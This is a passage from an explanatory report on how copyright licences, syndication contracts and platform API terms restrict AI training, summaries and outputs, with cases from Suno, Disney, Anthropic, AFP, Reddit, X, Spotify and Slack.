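Artist opt-in lets performers choose whether to allow some uses of their work or identity. When the Suno deal was announced, Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, said he wanted artists and songwriters to have an opt-in for their "name, image, likeness, voice and compositions in new AI songs", according to TheWrap's *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*.

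Kyncl's promise concerns what appears in new songs, and it doesn't clearly cover training. Suno trained v6 on licensed Warner music and launched it in September. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), described opt-in products built around individual artists as "what comes next". On the public evidence, a Warner singer's recordings could have gone into v6 before anyone offered that singer a choice. Believe, a French music company that distributes independent artists, appears to have a stricter arrangement, since Axios reported that music from *participating* Believe artists was being added to the models.

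Suno also blocks requests for songs in the likeness of a known artist. Shulman (2026) explains in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly* that if a user names a singer, the system replaces the name with a description of musical characteristics. Suno left artists' names out of the labels on its training data, and it uses outside technology to screen uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised copying.

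The filter stops users from requesting an imitation by name, but a good description could still get them quite close to one. For example, the filter might turn a request for a breakup song in the style of Olivia Rodrigo into one for loud guitars and a young female voice, and the result might still resemble her. Singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists brought a proposed class action against Suno on 1 September 2026, alleging that it exploited their names and likenesses without consent. Suno says the claims have no merit.

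Suno says it has never allowed prompts for specific artists, so the ban predates its licence with Warner. The licence adds a way for an artist to lift it. In *A new chapter in music creation*, Suno promised that users could build songs around the sounds of Warner artists who opt in, and that those artists would be paid.

### Disney's characters in Sora

The film industry's best-known licence of this kind collapsed before fans could use it. In December 2025 Disney announced a three-year agreement with OpenAI covering Sora, an app that made short videos from written requests, and the image generator in ChatGPT. The agreement would have let users include more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars in their videos and images, along with the characters' costumes, vehicles and settings. Disney would also have shown selected videos on its Disney+ streaming service and invested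 $1 billion in OpenAI.

Disney's agreement with OpenAI excluded performers' likenesses and voices. Disney therefore offered animated, masked and creature characters, and illustrated versions of characters that actors had played on screen. A fan could have requested a drawing of Han Solo, for example, but not Harrison Ford's face. OpenAI also committed to age-appropriate policies and controls against harmful content.

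On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it was closing Sora, and its partnership with Disney ended too. Disney told TheWrap it respected the decision to leave video generation. BusinessDay cited sources who said that the companies had never completed the agreement and that no money had changed hands. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), Disney was to receive stock warrants (rights to buy shares) and no cash licensing fee.

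Disney negotiated detailed rules for OpenAI's Sora, including restrictions on faces and voices, but OpenAI could still drop the product. Because Sora was central to the deal, those restrictions applied to little once OpenAI abandoned it. A newspaper that licenses its articles to an AI company for several products is less affected if the company drops one of them.

Disney has since pursued the same aims with other partners. In August 2026 it agreed to let TikTok users make short videos drawing on its films and shows (CBS News, *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars*). Some of these videos will go to Disney+, according to Lang (2026), *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*. In November Disney and Adobe announced a partnership on generative models tailored to Disney's properties (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to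 Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). A model built around one studio's characters gives that studio more direct influence over the product than it could have had over Sora.

### Lyrics guardrails without a licence

Rightsholders can also get rules on outputs by suing. In October 2023 the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic, alleging that its assistant Claude reproduced their lyrics, sometimes for users who asked for a new song without naming the old one. The two sides then agreed on guardrails, and Eumi Lee, a federal judge in California, approved the agreement in January 2025.

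Anthropic must keep its existing guardrails against reproducing lyrics and apply consistent ones to new models and products. It may change how the guardrails work as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers find lyrics getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and then state in writing how it will fix the problem or that it won't. The publishers can take a dispute to the court.

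The agreement covers reproduction in whole or in part, so it avoids the loophole in the HarperCollins word cap. It also gives the publishers a way to report new loopholes. But it sets no failure rate that would count as a breach, and the publishers receive no fee.

The agreement left open whether Anthropic may train on the lyrics. In March 2025 Judge Lee refused to stop it from doing so while the case continued. She observed that the publishers were in effect asking her to define a licensing market before anyone had settled the fair use question. The case was still going when the court held a hearing in October 2026, three years after the publishers sued. By then the guardrails, which took effect without a ruling on training, had governed Claude's answers for well over a year.

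### Artists, independents and existing users

Some musicians object that labels made these deals without consulting them. The artist opt-ins are partly a response to this, but they don't make clear how artists will be paid. Constantin (2026), in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, points out that the labels have joined while artists still have no payment structure. Brody says Suno shares revenue with rightsholders, but he declined to disclose the terms.

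The rightsholder is often the label, and the artist's share depends on a separate contract with the label. Manatt's *What UMG's AI Partnerships with Udio and Stability AI Mean for Artists* raises questions about accounting, audits, notice and recoupment. Under recoupment, the label keeps an artist's royalties until they have repaid its advance, so a singer who opts in could earn money for the label for years before receiving any.

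Other artists welcome the deals. Ali Gatie, a singer-songwriter, already lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno. He told Axios that artists should help improve AI "rather than sitting on the sidelines". He expects this kind of remixing to become very popular "if there is a way to monetize it".

Independent labels had little part in the first settlements, which mattered because Universal and Warner were deciding how Udio and Suno would work. They now have more ways to take part. Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, made a deal with ElevenLabs in August 2025. In April 2026, Believe was blocking the distribution of songs made with Suno, but it signed a deal with Suno that September. Believe also owns TuneCore, a service that self-releasing musicians use to get songs onto streaming platforms.

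Believe's artists can choose whether to take part, but Warner had announced the product's main limits about ten months before they joined. An independent musician who stays out gets no fee, though she may benefit if the caps reduce the number of AI songs competing with hers. Some smaller rights owners prefer to sue. Round Hill Music, a publisher, sued Suno in August 2026 for damages that it says could reach $1 billion, and has said it doesn't intend to settle.

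Existing users took no part in any of these negotiations. Suno says that the caps won't affect the vast majority of them, that every song stays playable on the site, and that paying subscribers keep commercial rights in what they download. It announced the caps on 10 August, more than three weeks before they began, so users had time to save their songs, whereas Udio had given no notice.

The reply is weakest for people who had already paid. The download caps cover songs made before September. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* includes a question about subscribers who bought an annual plan with unlimited downloads, but the answer only explains how to cancel, and subscribers who cancel fall back to the free limits.

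## How AI restrictions pass down the syndication and resale chain

Articles and books often reach an AI system through several businesses. A regional newspaper may supply a news agency, the agency a business database, and the database a bank that runs its own AI assistant. The newspaper has a contract only with the agency, so a ban on AI summaries reaches the bank only if every contract in the chain includes it. Suno, by contrast, signed its music licences itself and deals directly with its subscribers, so it can apply a new limit to all of them by changing its software.

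### How a flow-down clause works

Publishers try to extend AI restrictions down the resale chain with flow-down clauses, which require each recipient to impose the same limits on the next. Suppose a newspaper bans AI summaries of its stories and licenses them to an agency, which supplies a database used by a bank. Under a flow-down clause, the agency must put the ban into its contract with the database and require the database to put it into its own customers' contracts. The bank must then impose the ban on anyone who handles the stories for it, such as the vendor of its AI assistant. Each contract has to state the ban specifically. If the agency's contract says only that "customers must respect copyright," it passes on very little of the restriction, because copyright doesn't protect the facts in the stories.

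If the database leaves the ban out of its contract with the bank, the bank has made no promise about AI, and the newspaper can't sue it for breach of contract. The newspaper has no contract with the database either. It has a claim against the agency if the agency promised that everyone further down the chain would comply, but not if the agency promised only to include the clause in its own contracts and did so. The newspaper could still sue the bank for copyright infringement, subject to the usual defences.

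English law makes an exception to privity in the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999, which lets someone enforce a contract they didn't sign if its terms say so or were meant to benefit them. Companies often exclude this right. The Press Association's *Mediapoint Service Commercial Terms* do so in governing the British news agency's supply of stories to the UK Department for Transport, under a five-year contract that began in June 2023. The terms don't mention AI, but they oblige the department to respect any restriction that the agency's outside suppliers impose, including one introduced after the contract began. A supplier could therefore add an AI ban today, and the department would have to follow it. Only the Press Association could sue over a breach, unless the supplier had used its right to ask the department to sign a separate agreement.

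For photographs, PA Images can instead require a licensee to enforce the licensee's own platform terms against users, or to help PA do so in the licensee's name, with PA paying the reasonable expenses. This works only if the platform's terms contain the AI restriction.

In Australia, copyright owners get a direct contract with the end customer by making the middleman their agent. Copyright Agency, a non-profit, licenses work for publishers and authors. Media-monitoring firms, which send clients clippings that mention them, act as its agents when they grant clients the right to copy and share articles, according to *Information for clients of Media Monitoring Organisations*. The firms must give each client the terms of this "Downstream Licence" within seven days of its start, as Copyright Agency's *Media Monitoring* explains. British clients of such firms generally need their own licence from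 NLA Media Access, the newspapers' licensing body, according to the government's page on the *NLA Media Access Limited web end user licence*. In both countries the client deals with the owners' representative, so there is less damage if a monitoring firm leaves a clause out of its own contract with the client.

### What news agencies allow

News agencies rarely publish their contracts, but one between Agence France-Presse and the Lebanese broadcaster Télé Liban is public (AFP, 2025). Télé Liban pays $2,000 a month for text, photo and video feeds. It may put them into AI tools that it owns or controls, but only in the cases listed in an exhibit to the contract.

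Other clauses limit what such a tool could produce. In television programmes, Télé Liban may use AFP's stories only "As Source", which means combining them with information from elsewhere. The definition excludes summarising a complete story, so if a tool turned one AFP story into a thirty-second script for a newsreader, the script would fall outside the television licence. On its website, Télé Liban may also publish stories almost unaltered, including versions cut down to a news brief. An AI summary there might count as a permitted brief or as a substantial rewrite, which the licence doesn't cover. Except for ready-made videos, a person has to select whatever Télé Liban publishes.

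Télé Liban may not sublicense AFP's material. Its website must either carry a standard notice that AFP supplies or have terms that limit readers to personal, non-commercial use and forbid scraping and redistribution. Neither the notice nor the required terms mention AI. A reader who pastes an AFP story into a chatbot out of curiosity could reasonably call that personal use.

AFP deals with crawlers separately, since they don't agree to website terms. It invokes the opt-out from text and data mining in French law, which implements the EU exception, and Télé Liban must take steps to tell third parties about the opt-out, for example with a machine-readable mark on its site. The opt-out counts even if a crawler's operator hasn't signed anything, at least where EU law applies.

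The strictest terms apply to social networks. If a platform uses AFP's material for its own purposes, or announces plans to, Télé Liban immediately loses the right to post AFP's material there and must take down what it has posted if AFP asks. A network could trigger this by announcing that it would train AI on public posts.

AFP has a commercial reason for these limits. It sells the same rights itself, and a broadcaster free to pass AFP's newswire to any chatbot would undercut those sales. In January 2025 AFP agreed to let the French company Mistral use its stories to answer questions in Mistral's chatbot. On the same day Google announced a similar agreement with the Associated Press, as Kuwait Times' *AFP strikes deal for France's Mistral AI to use news articles* (2025) reports.

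### Licences for AI summaries at work

Matt Rogerson of the *Financial Times* told Digiday that a growing number of institutions and companies were taking "AI summarization licenses". According to Digiday's *'The net is tightening' on AI scraping*, the *FT*, *The Economist* and the Associated Press have let corporate clients with private language models fetch their content through an API. These deals bypass the resale chain because the publisher contracts directly with the company that runs the model. But a bank that follows hundreds of newspapers is unlikely to sign a contract with each one, so databases such as Factiva still have customers. Jinfo's *Content provider perspectives on AI licensing* (2026), based on interviews with content providers, reports among its main findings that aggregators are in a stronger position and that providers fear losing control of their content.

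Another route is through licensing bodies such as the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which licenses copying from books, journals and magazines in Britain and makes its terms public. The CLA's *Public Administration Licence Application Form* (2025) allows civil servants to use extracts as prompts for an AI tool if the rightsholder has opted in. The tool must belong to another company whose terms forbid it to train on the prompts. If the vendor changes its terms to allow training, the department must refuse the change or stop using the tool for this work. This flow-down clause extends the restriction to the licensee's software supplier. The definition of a permitted tool appears to exclude a model that the department built itself, which is odd because an in-house system might be the safest place for the extracts.

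The licence also limits how summaries can be used. An internal summary may include substantial parts of the original, but one that leaves the department may not. It must also cite the work and stay out of commercial products. Staff can't save the outputs as an electronic library, so an assistant that kept every past answer in a searchable store could put the department in breach. The CLA's *Business Licence Information Pack* (2025) offers companies similar permission to prompt approved tools, and it covers press cuttings from licensed suppliers.

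The CLA's AI permission doesn't cover works it licenses through the Copyright Clearance Center, its American counterpart. An official could therefore copy an American journal article for a colleague but couldn't paste it into a chatbot under the same licence. The Copyright Clearance Center sells AI rights in its own annual licence, according to Copyright Agency's *Collective licensing for AI* (2026).

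An Australian company can hold two licences for the same article, one forbidding AI use that the other allows. The Downstream Licence that comes with a clipping service forbids "any use involving AI systems or tools", according to Copyright Agency's *Downstream Licence FAQs for customers of licensed media monitoring organisations* (2026). The separate Annual Business Licence has allowed staff to use news articles as prompts since May 2025. It doesn't cover training or the use of open AI tools that would capture the content outside the business, as the Australian Society of Authors explains.

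A company with only the Downstream Licence can break it by accident. It may save clippings on a shared drive for up to 12 months, but it may not store them anywhere an AI tool can reach. If it later installs an AI assistant that searches the drive, it is in breach for keeping clippings there that it saved lawfully, even if nobody asks the assistant about them.

Monitoring firms may use AI to classify articles and improve search, but they may not run generative AI on the articles. Copyright Agency was consulting publishers about possible exceptions. Several publishers, including News Corp Australia and Australian Community Media, which owns regional papers such as the *Newcastle Herald*, are outside the scheme and license monitoring firms directly. Marketing-Interactive's *News Corp launches corporate copyright licence as AI raises compliance risk* reports that News Corp Australia also sells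 companies its own licence, which covers articles used as AI prompts. A client therefore has to check which publisher each clipping came from to know whether its AI assistant may process it.

NLA Media Access' *Details of Licensing Scheme* (2026) lets clients of a monitoring firm open its clippings for only 28 days and bars them from building an archive. Access for a year adds 10% to the cost of the licence, and indefinite access adds 30%. A client whose AI assistant keeps clippings in its index for longer than 28 days would need one of these extensions, as well as any permission for the AI use itself. Summaries were already treated separately in 2015, when the *NLA MMO Licence* gave monitoring firms no rights "in respect of Summaries".

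University libraries are in a harder position than companies because a library signs a publisher's licence for thousands of students and researchers who never see it, and any of them can upload a journal article to a chatbot. The library can't realistically enforce a ban on all AI use, and such a ban could block research that some laws protect from contract terms. A rule like the CLA's would be easier to follow, because the university could supply an approved tool whose vendor is barred from training on uploads. In Australia, where a statutory licence covers educational copying, Copyright Agency said in May 2026 that it was still discussing with the sector which AI activities the licence allows.

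### Rights the publisher never held

A publisher can't pass on rights it doesn't have. Newspapers normally own what their staff write, but freelancers keep their copyright unless they sign it away, and many commissions cover only publication in the paper and on its website. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that newspapers and magazines had infringed freelancers' copyright by licensing their articles to databases without permission. An old contract that doesn't mention AI raises much the same question of whether the publisher can license the work for AI use.

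Télé Liban's contract with AFP bars it from syndicating AFP's stories to third parties, so the broadcaster would have to remove them before selling its archive to an AI company. AFP promises that its material won't infringe copyright, but only in the form in which AFP delivers it, so Télé Liban might not be able to rely on that promise if an AI summary caused a copyright dispute.

The buyer at the end of the chain can't easily check which AI restrictions apply. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* that content loses its licence information as one company copies it from another. They cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% omitted the licence. Of the 73 public data deals they examined, only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the content. Most terms are secret, so the true number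 may be higher.

Author opt-ins, like the one HarperCollins used, close the gap by getting permission from the person who holds the right. This is practical for a list of books. A newspaper archive may contain work by thousands of freelancers, some of them dead or impossible to trace, so asking each one would cost more than most deals could cover. The CLA's opt-in has a different weakness, because it comes from the "rightsholder", which the licence defines as whoever owns or controls the copyright. A publisher that controls the copyright can opt in, and the CLA's terms don't require it to ask the author first.

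### AI answers in books already sold

In December 2025, Amazon added a feature called Ask This Book to some Kindle devices and its iPhone app. A reader highlights a passage or types a question, and an AI model answers from the text of the book. The feature covered books people had already bought or borrowed, and neither authors nor publishers could opt out. An e-book retailer controls the reading software, so it can add a feature to a book years after the sale without changing the file.

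Amazon told the Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation, that the feature extends Kindle's existing search function and needs no licence. It said the model uses the book only as a prompt and neither retains it nor trains on it. Amazon also argued that readers had been asking search engines the same questions for years, and that the new feature spares them spoilers. The Authors Guild (2025) replied that a chatbot that explains and summarises a book is closer to an annotated edition, for which publishers and authors should negotiate separate rights. It also feared that Amazon, which dominates e-book sales, would destroy a new market for licensed book chatbots before authors could earn anything from it.

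Amazon's argument is strongest for a question such as "who is this character?", where the answer amounts to a clever search of a book the reader already has. It weakens as answers grow longer. A chapter-by-chapter summary could replace a published study guide, even though the model doesn't train on the book.

Even if the feature needs a licence, it is unclear who could grant one. The Guild says most publishing contracts, retail agreements and platform terms don't cover such uses. If authors kept the right to interactive editions, a publisher that sold Amazon permission would be selling a right it didn't own. An author with no contract with Amazon would have to rely on copyright.

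Two weeks after the launch, Cader (2025) reported in *Amazon Has Constrained "Ask This Book"* that Amazon had limited the feature. In January 2026 the Guild welcomed the changes but still wanted Amazon to ask permission and pay.

### One report through five contracts

Suppose a freelancer writes a story for an invented regional paper, the *Courier*, about inspectors who found a leaking tank at a chemicals plant. The story then passes through a chain of contracts with terms loosely based on those described above.

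| Contract | What it provides about AI |
|---|---|
| Freelancer and *Courier* | Nothing. She keeps her copyright and allows publication in print and online and supply to news agencies. |
| *Courier* and news agency | No AI training or summaries. The agency must put the same ban in its customers' contracts and make them pass it on. |
| Agency and business database | The same ban, with the same duty to pass it on. |
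| Database and insurer | Nothing. The insurer signed in 2023 for "internal use only", and third parties can't enforce the contract. |
| Insurer and AI vendor | The vendor may not train on the insurer's documents. |

The insurer's assistant stores the article. An underwriter asks about the plant, and the assistant answers that inspectors found a leaking tank there in March. She puts that answer in an email to an outside broker.

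The agency has kept its promise to the *Courier*, but the database broke its agreement with the agency by not passing the ban on to the insurer. The agency could sue the database, though it may not want to lose a customer over one regional story, and the *Courier* can't sue in the agency's place.

The insurer has a good argument that an assistant for its own staff is internal use, so the assistant can write the summary without breaching the contracts. The email is more doubtful because it may breach the "internal use" term if that term covers a single fact restated in new words. Only the database provider could complain, though, because the AI vendor made its promise only to the insurer. The broker has made no promises, so it may repeat the fact freely.

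Copyright gives the owner a better claim against the insurer. The database couldn't license AI uses that the agency had withheld, so the insurer's stored copy may infringe even though the insurer didn't know about the ban. But the freelancer owns the copyright, and the *Courier* generally can't bring that claim if it has only a non-exclusive licence. The freelancer can bring it, but she probably doesn't know that the insurer has her article.

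A direct licence on the Australian model would have stopped the insurer from storing the report where its assistant could read it. A clause like the Press Association's would also have helped by letting the database impose the ban on the insurer partway through the contract, though somebody at the database would still have had to tell the insurer.

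## API licences and the power to cut off access

A platform that supplies data through an API can refuse requests from an insurer's software, while a newspaper can do little about an insurer several contracts down the chain.

Suppose a developer wants to build an app that gathers posts about floods from X (formerly Twitter) and has an AI model summarise them every hour. She must first accept the Developer Agreement, which X (2025) last updated in October 2025, by clicking a button or just by using the data. She also needs a verified phone number. X gives her a key, a string of characters that her program sends with each request to identify her.

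The API key gives X control over a developer's app for as long as the app runs. X can limit how many requests the app makes in a given period (a rate limit), monitor how it uses the data and require the developer to move to a different access tier. X can also inspect the developer's records, normally no more than once a year. The developer may put posts in the app or analyse them only "as explicitly approved by X", and may change a post only to format it for display. An AI summary goes beyond formatting, so a developer who plans to offer one would be wise to get X's approval before launch. If someone deletes a post, the developer must try to delete any copy as soon as possible, and within 24 hours if X or the post's author asks in writing.

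X can suspend a licensee without notice if it reasonably believes they have broken any term, or if supplying them is "no longer commercially viable". It can also end the agreement for any reason. The licensee must then delete everything they obtained, and X can demand evidence, such as a screenshot, within ten business days. A licensee who thinks X made a mistake has a year to sue, and the agreement caps X's total liability at $50.

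A publisher that suspects an AI company of breaking a ban on summaries has to find proof and go to court, and the summaries continue unless a judge orders the company to stop. X, by contrast, can cut off a developer's access on suspicion alone. The developer then has to sue, which hardly any would do for $50.

The music service Spotify went further in some respects. Under Spotify's (2023) Developer Terms, any breach ended a developer's licence automatically and without notice, and Spotify could cut off an app while still investigating it. Developers also had to tell their users that Spotify could enforce the app's user agreement directly. That helps with the privity problem that prevents a newspaper from suing its agency's customers, at least where courts recognise such third-party rights. Spotify issued newer terms in May 2025, and its current policy still lets it revoke access after a review.

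Revoking an API key, like cutting off a newspaper's feed, only stops the supply of new data. A flood app is useless without today's posts, so its developer has a strong reason to obey the licence. An AI company that has already trained on ten years of posts could lose its key and keep the model. A screenshot of an empty folder, offered as proof of deletion, wouldn't reveal a second copy. Suppliers under negotiated licences can also stop a feed, and Alexi lost its data feed during its dispute with Fastcase.

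A platform cannot revoke an API key from a company that never had one. Reddit alleges in a lawsuit that Perplexity and several scraping companies bypassed its API licensing altogether (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025).

### Training, summaries and mixing data

Reddit added a rule on AI training to its API terms in April 2023 (quoted in The Decoder, *Reddit ends its role as a free AI training data goldmine*). Any commercial use of its API data also requires Reddit's approval, according to a statement in BetaNews' *Google can now train AI with Reddit posts*. X banned AI training on 4 June 2025 (Vidonne, 2025, *X ban using its content or API*). Spotify's current Developer Policy (Spotify, 2025) took effect on 15 May 2025, but its 2023 terms already banned training.

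Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, tightened its API terms on 29 May 2025 for new apps and on 30 June for existing ones, according to its *API Terms of Service updates* (2025). *Using the Real-time Search API* sets out Slack's rules for AI apps that search messages.

| Platform | Date of training rule | Training | AI summaries | Combining with other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | April 2023 | Banned "without the express permission of rightsholders" | Reddit must approve commercial uses | Reddit must approve commercial uses |
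| X | June 2025 | No using posts to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model" | Developers may modify posts "only to format" them, unless X approves more | No ad targeting outside X with posts, alone or "bundled with third party data" |
| Spotify | By May 2023 | No training of any AI model | Developers may not "otherwise ingest Spotify Content" into a model | No product "integrated with streams or content from another service" |
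| Slack | May 2025 | "You may not use any of this data for training" | Allowed in answer to a user's query | Allowed at the time of the query, but apps "must not store or copy" the data |

X bans developers from training foundation models, which are large and general-purpose, while Spotify's ban covers any machine learning model. A developer who trains a small program to separate posts about real floods from jokes about floods could therefore argue that X's ban doesn't cover her. Spotify's ban also uses the word "ingest", which covers grounding, because an app that asks a chatbot to describe someone's playlist has to feed it the playlist. Spotify separately forbids developers to analyse its content "for any purpose", which would rule out much of what an AI music app might do.

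Slack allows grounding, in which an app fetches messages and passes them to a language model to answer an employee's question, but it doesn't allow the app to keep them. *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (National Law Review, 2025) interpreted the new terms as prohibiting any use of the data in language models and warned that companies would have to redesign their in-house models. Slack's own instructions for feeding messages to a model suggest that this interpretation was too broad. Slack (2025) clarified in October that its limits on distributed apps and on the search API apply to third parties, not to a customer's internal tools.

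Slack also relies on rate limits. Since May 2025, new commercial apps outside the Marketplace, its reviewed app store, can read conversations only once a minute and get at most 15 messages each time, according to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025). Copying a million messages at that speed would take about 46 days. A company's own internal app can fetch 1,000 messages at a time, 50 times a minute, and would finish in 20 minutes. The limit makes it impractical for any unlisted vendor to index a new customer's messages, so Slack doesn't have to find out which vendors want to. Unlisted apps that a customer had already installed are exempt for that customer.

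### Reddit's ban and its paying customers

Reddit introduced its training ban along with a paid exception. In April 2023 it announced a "premium access point" for companies that wanted higher limits and "broader usage rights" (Fortune, 2023). Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said conversations on Reddit were extremely valuable to the models behind chatbots.

The ban is oddly worded, because the rightsholders in Reddit posts are mostly the people who wrote them. Taken literally, it requires a developer who wants to train on a thread about bicycle repair to get permission from everyone who posted in it. According to The Decoder, Reddit's FAQ requires only the company's permission, which Reddit sells.

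Google became a Reddit customer in early 2024 for a reported $60 million a year. Google said the deal would give it "efficient and structured access to fresher information" and help it display and train on posts. It also said the deal didn't change its use of pages that anyone can crawl, which fits Sag's view that Google wasn't paying to avoid a copyright suit from Reddit. Reddit said its general terms stayed the same for everyone else. OpenAI signed a deal for access to the same API in May 2024.

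Reddit doesn't publish its licensing income separately but includes it in "other revenue", which came to $36 million in the third quarter of 2025, against $549 million from advertising (PPC Land, *Reddit hits 116m users as Google search traffic remains flat*). A year later, total revenue was $895 million (EconoTimes, *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further*, 2026), of which advertising brought in $847 million (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026). That leaves about $48 million, a third more than the year before, but non-advertising revenue fell from about 6% to 5% of the total. If Google still pays $60 million a year, or $15 million a quarter, it accounts for just under a third of the $48 million.

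Reddit's advertising revenue depends on visitors, and its visits from search engines fell by more than a million a week on average in October 2026. Reddit warned that its daily audience could shrink by a low double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. In talks with Google in 2025, it reportedly asked for more traffic as well as more money. Google pays Reddit for its posts and can use them to answer questions without sending anyone to the site. A $15 million quarterly fee would make up for little of the advertising revenue lost if Reddit's audience shrank that much.

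Vargas (2026) reports in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* that Reddit is testing a mode that shows posts only to logged-in users, partly to keep AI companies from scraping the posts. This would give Reddit some of the control over its website that it has over its API. Every reader, even someone looking up a bicycle repair, would have to create an account and accept the terms, and Reddit could close the account of anyone who copied too much.

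X's ban on AI training also has exceptions. KnowTechie's *X (Twitter) locks down data, no more free AI training from tweets* reports that X's third-party collaborators can still train on posts unless users opt out.

### Researchers, small developers and rivals

Academics who study social media lost some of their access to Reddit's data when the company restricted its API. In August 2024 the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) in the US Congress wrote to Reddit, noting its history of providing data to researchers and journalists and arguing that access for researchers had proved workable and could protect privacy. NetLab UFRJ's *Reddit*, an assessment by a Brazilian university laboratory, finds that the API is still free for non-commercial research, within rate limits and other conditions.

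X imposes tighter conditions. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give approved researchers access to data. X lets these researchers use its data only to study systemic risks in the EU, and only as far as the law requires. They can't share the data with anyone outside their approved application, except with regulators or where the law requires it, so another team would need its own access to check their results. X's agreement also treats counts of active accounts as confidential information for internal use, so a researcher who used the API to estimate such a count and published it would appear to be in breach.

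Spotify's API restrictions have hit small developers hardest. Since early 2026, an app in Development Mode, the tier for hobbyists and newcomers, can have only five users and fetch fewer kinds of data, according to Spotify's *Update on Developer Access and Platform Security* (2026). Some developers had avoided earlier limits by having each user register for their own key. Headphonesty's *Spotify Just Killed Thousands of Third-Party Music Apps* (2026) reports that the new rules make this unworkable and quotes a developer who could no longer look up a song's tempo.

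In July 2026 Spotify loosened its limits slightly by letting each developer register 25 apps, up from one. But it now counts requests per account, so 25 apps together get no more data than one did (Spotify, *Web API Changelog*, 2026). A developer needs extended access to grow. In *Updating the Criteria for Web API Extended Access* (2025), Spotify said its stricter criteria for that tier should affect less than 1% of developers. Even if that is right, those developers could run most of the apps with a large following.

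Platforms can also use their terms against competitors. Glean sells software that searches everything a company's staff have written, and it used to keep an index of its customers' Slack messages. Slack's 2025 terms require Glean to delete messages right after use, according to Thomas Morgan of the news site Salesforce Ben. Glean told customers that the change limited their results to the "scope and quality of Slack's search technology".

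The complaint is partly justified, because Slack's search API finds messages by meaning only for customers whose plan includes Slack's own AI search. For others it matches keywords, so a search for "revenue" misses a message about "profit". A Glean customer may therefore have to buy Slack's AI product to get good answers from Glean. But Slack's *Secure Data Connectivity for the Modern AI Era* (2025) describes a connection, developed with Anthropic, that lets other companies' AI agents use Slack messages.

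In June 2025, X banned third parties from training AI models on its posts, three months after Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, bought it. iAfrica notes that X had loosened its restrictions on third parties only the previous October, so a startup that planned a model around X posts that winter was relying on a rule that lasted about eight months. X says its changes aren't retroactive, which probably protects a model trained before the ban. But the latest terms govern any further use, so the startup couldn't safely train the next version on posts it already had.

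X, Spotify and Slack can change their API terms by posting new ones and treating continued use as acceptance. A newspaper that has signed a licensing deal with an AI company can't do this, because both sides have to agree to an amendment. According to National Law Review, Slack's changes matter most to customers that haven't negotiated their own terms, and a hobbyist with five users is unlikely to get the chance to negotiate.

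### Privacy, server load and payment

Slack has the best privacy case because its messages are private. It argues that bulk copies can expose sensitive conversations and undermine controls such as private channel membership. If Glean keeps its own copy, an employee who leaves a confidential channel might still find that channel's messages in Glean until Glean updates its records. But Slack could have dealt with much of the risk by requiring vendors to keep those permissions current instead of banning the index.

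The privacy argument is weaker for Reddit, which sells public posts to Google while restricting other buyers. But API terms can protect people whose posts are collected. Someone who deletes a post on X can require the flood app to remove it within a day, while a scraper hasn't agreed to remove deleted posts.

Spotify cites scale, automation and AI as new risks, according to Techzine's *Spotify puts the brakes on Developer Mode with stricter API rules*. Automated requests cost money to answer, and rate limits are a reasonable response. But that cost doesn't explain a ban on training, since a request puts the same load on the server whether the developer shows the result to a listener or uses it to train a model. Spotify's licensing obligations to labels and artists may explain the ban better. Spotify also uses its own listeners' data to improve its models, as Hypebot observes, so the ban leaves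 it with an advantage over outside developers.

Payment is the reason Reddit gives most openly for restricting access. In Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), Mike Masnick objects that an open web depends on people being able to build on one another's services, and that Reddit doesn't own the posts it charges for. He accepts that scrapers can burden a site. Reddit pays to host and organise the conversations, which gives it a fair claim to some of the money, but the people who wrote the posts get none. *The Economics of AI Training Data* examined 24 major deals and found that only 7 paid the original creators. Reddit's deal with Google was not one of them.

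## Finding out whether the terms are kept

A publisher that has to prove a breach in court will find most of the evidence on the AI company's own servers. The tighter of the two invented newspaper clauses has a 30-day storage limit, a 75-word cap and a ban on training. Anyone with an account can count the words in an answer, but nobody outside the company can see whether it deleted the article on day 30. Training is just as hard to detect, because it leaves no readable copy, and a chatbot that knows about a leaking tank may have learned of it from a rival paper or a Reddit post.

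### Usage reports and audits

The easiest evidence to get is the usage report that the company sends. If a report lists 40,000 answers that cited the newspaper in March, the newspaper can compare that with its own count of visits from the chatbot. But the company writes the report and decides what counts as a use. The report also covers only the licensed product, so it wouldn't show that an engineer had copied the same feed into a training dataset. Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan (2026), in *Aegon*, call this a "parallel pipeline". They think that only audit rights and statistical anomalies would expose it. They compare it with card payments, where a shop could process cards outside the approved system and the industry relies on audits and penalties.

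An audit right lets the publisher, or an accountant it appoints, examine the company's records. To check the newspaper's clause, the auditor would want the list of datasets in each training run, the deletion logs and the contents of the search index. If those records were accurate, the auditor could check nearly all of the clause's terms. However, the company has good reason to refuse access, since the records also contain other publishers' text, users' conversations and details of how it builds its models. The auditor's fee could also exceed the value of a small licence.

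X's own terms give it the right to a yearly inspection, but a regional newspaper would have to bargain for one. Outsiders don't know how many publishers have an audit right or whether any has used it. A yearly audit could miss a breach of the 30-day limit if the company cleared its storage the week before.

### Crawler and API logs

A server log records the time of each request, the address it came from and the name the program sent. API logs are stronger evidence because the key sent with each request identifies the customer. On an ordinary website, the publisher depends on crawler operators to identify their programs honestly.

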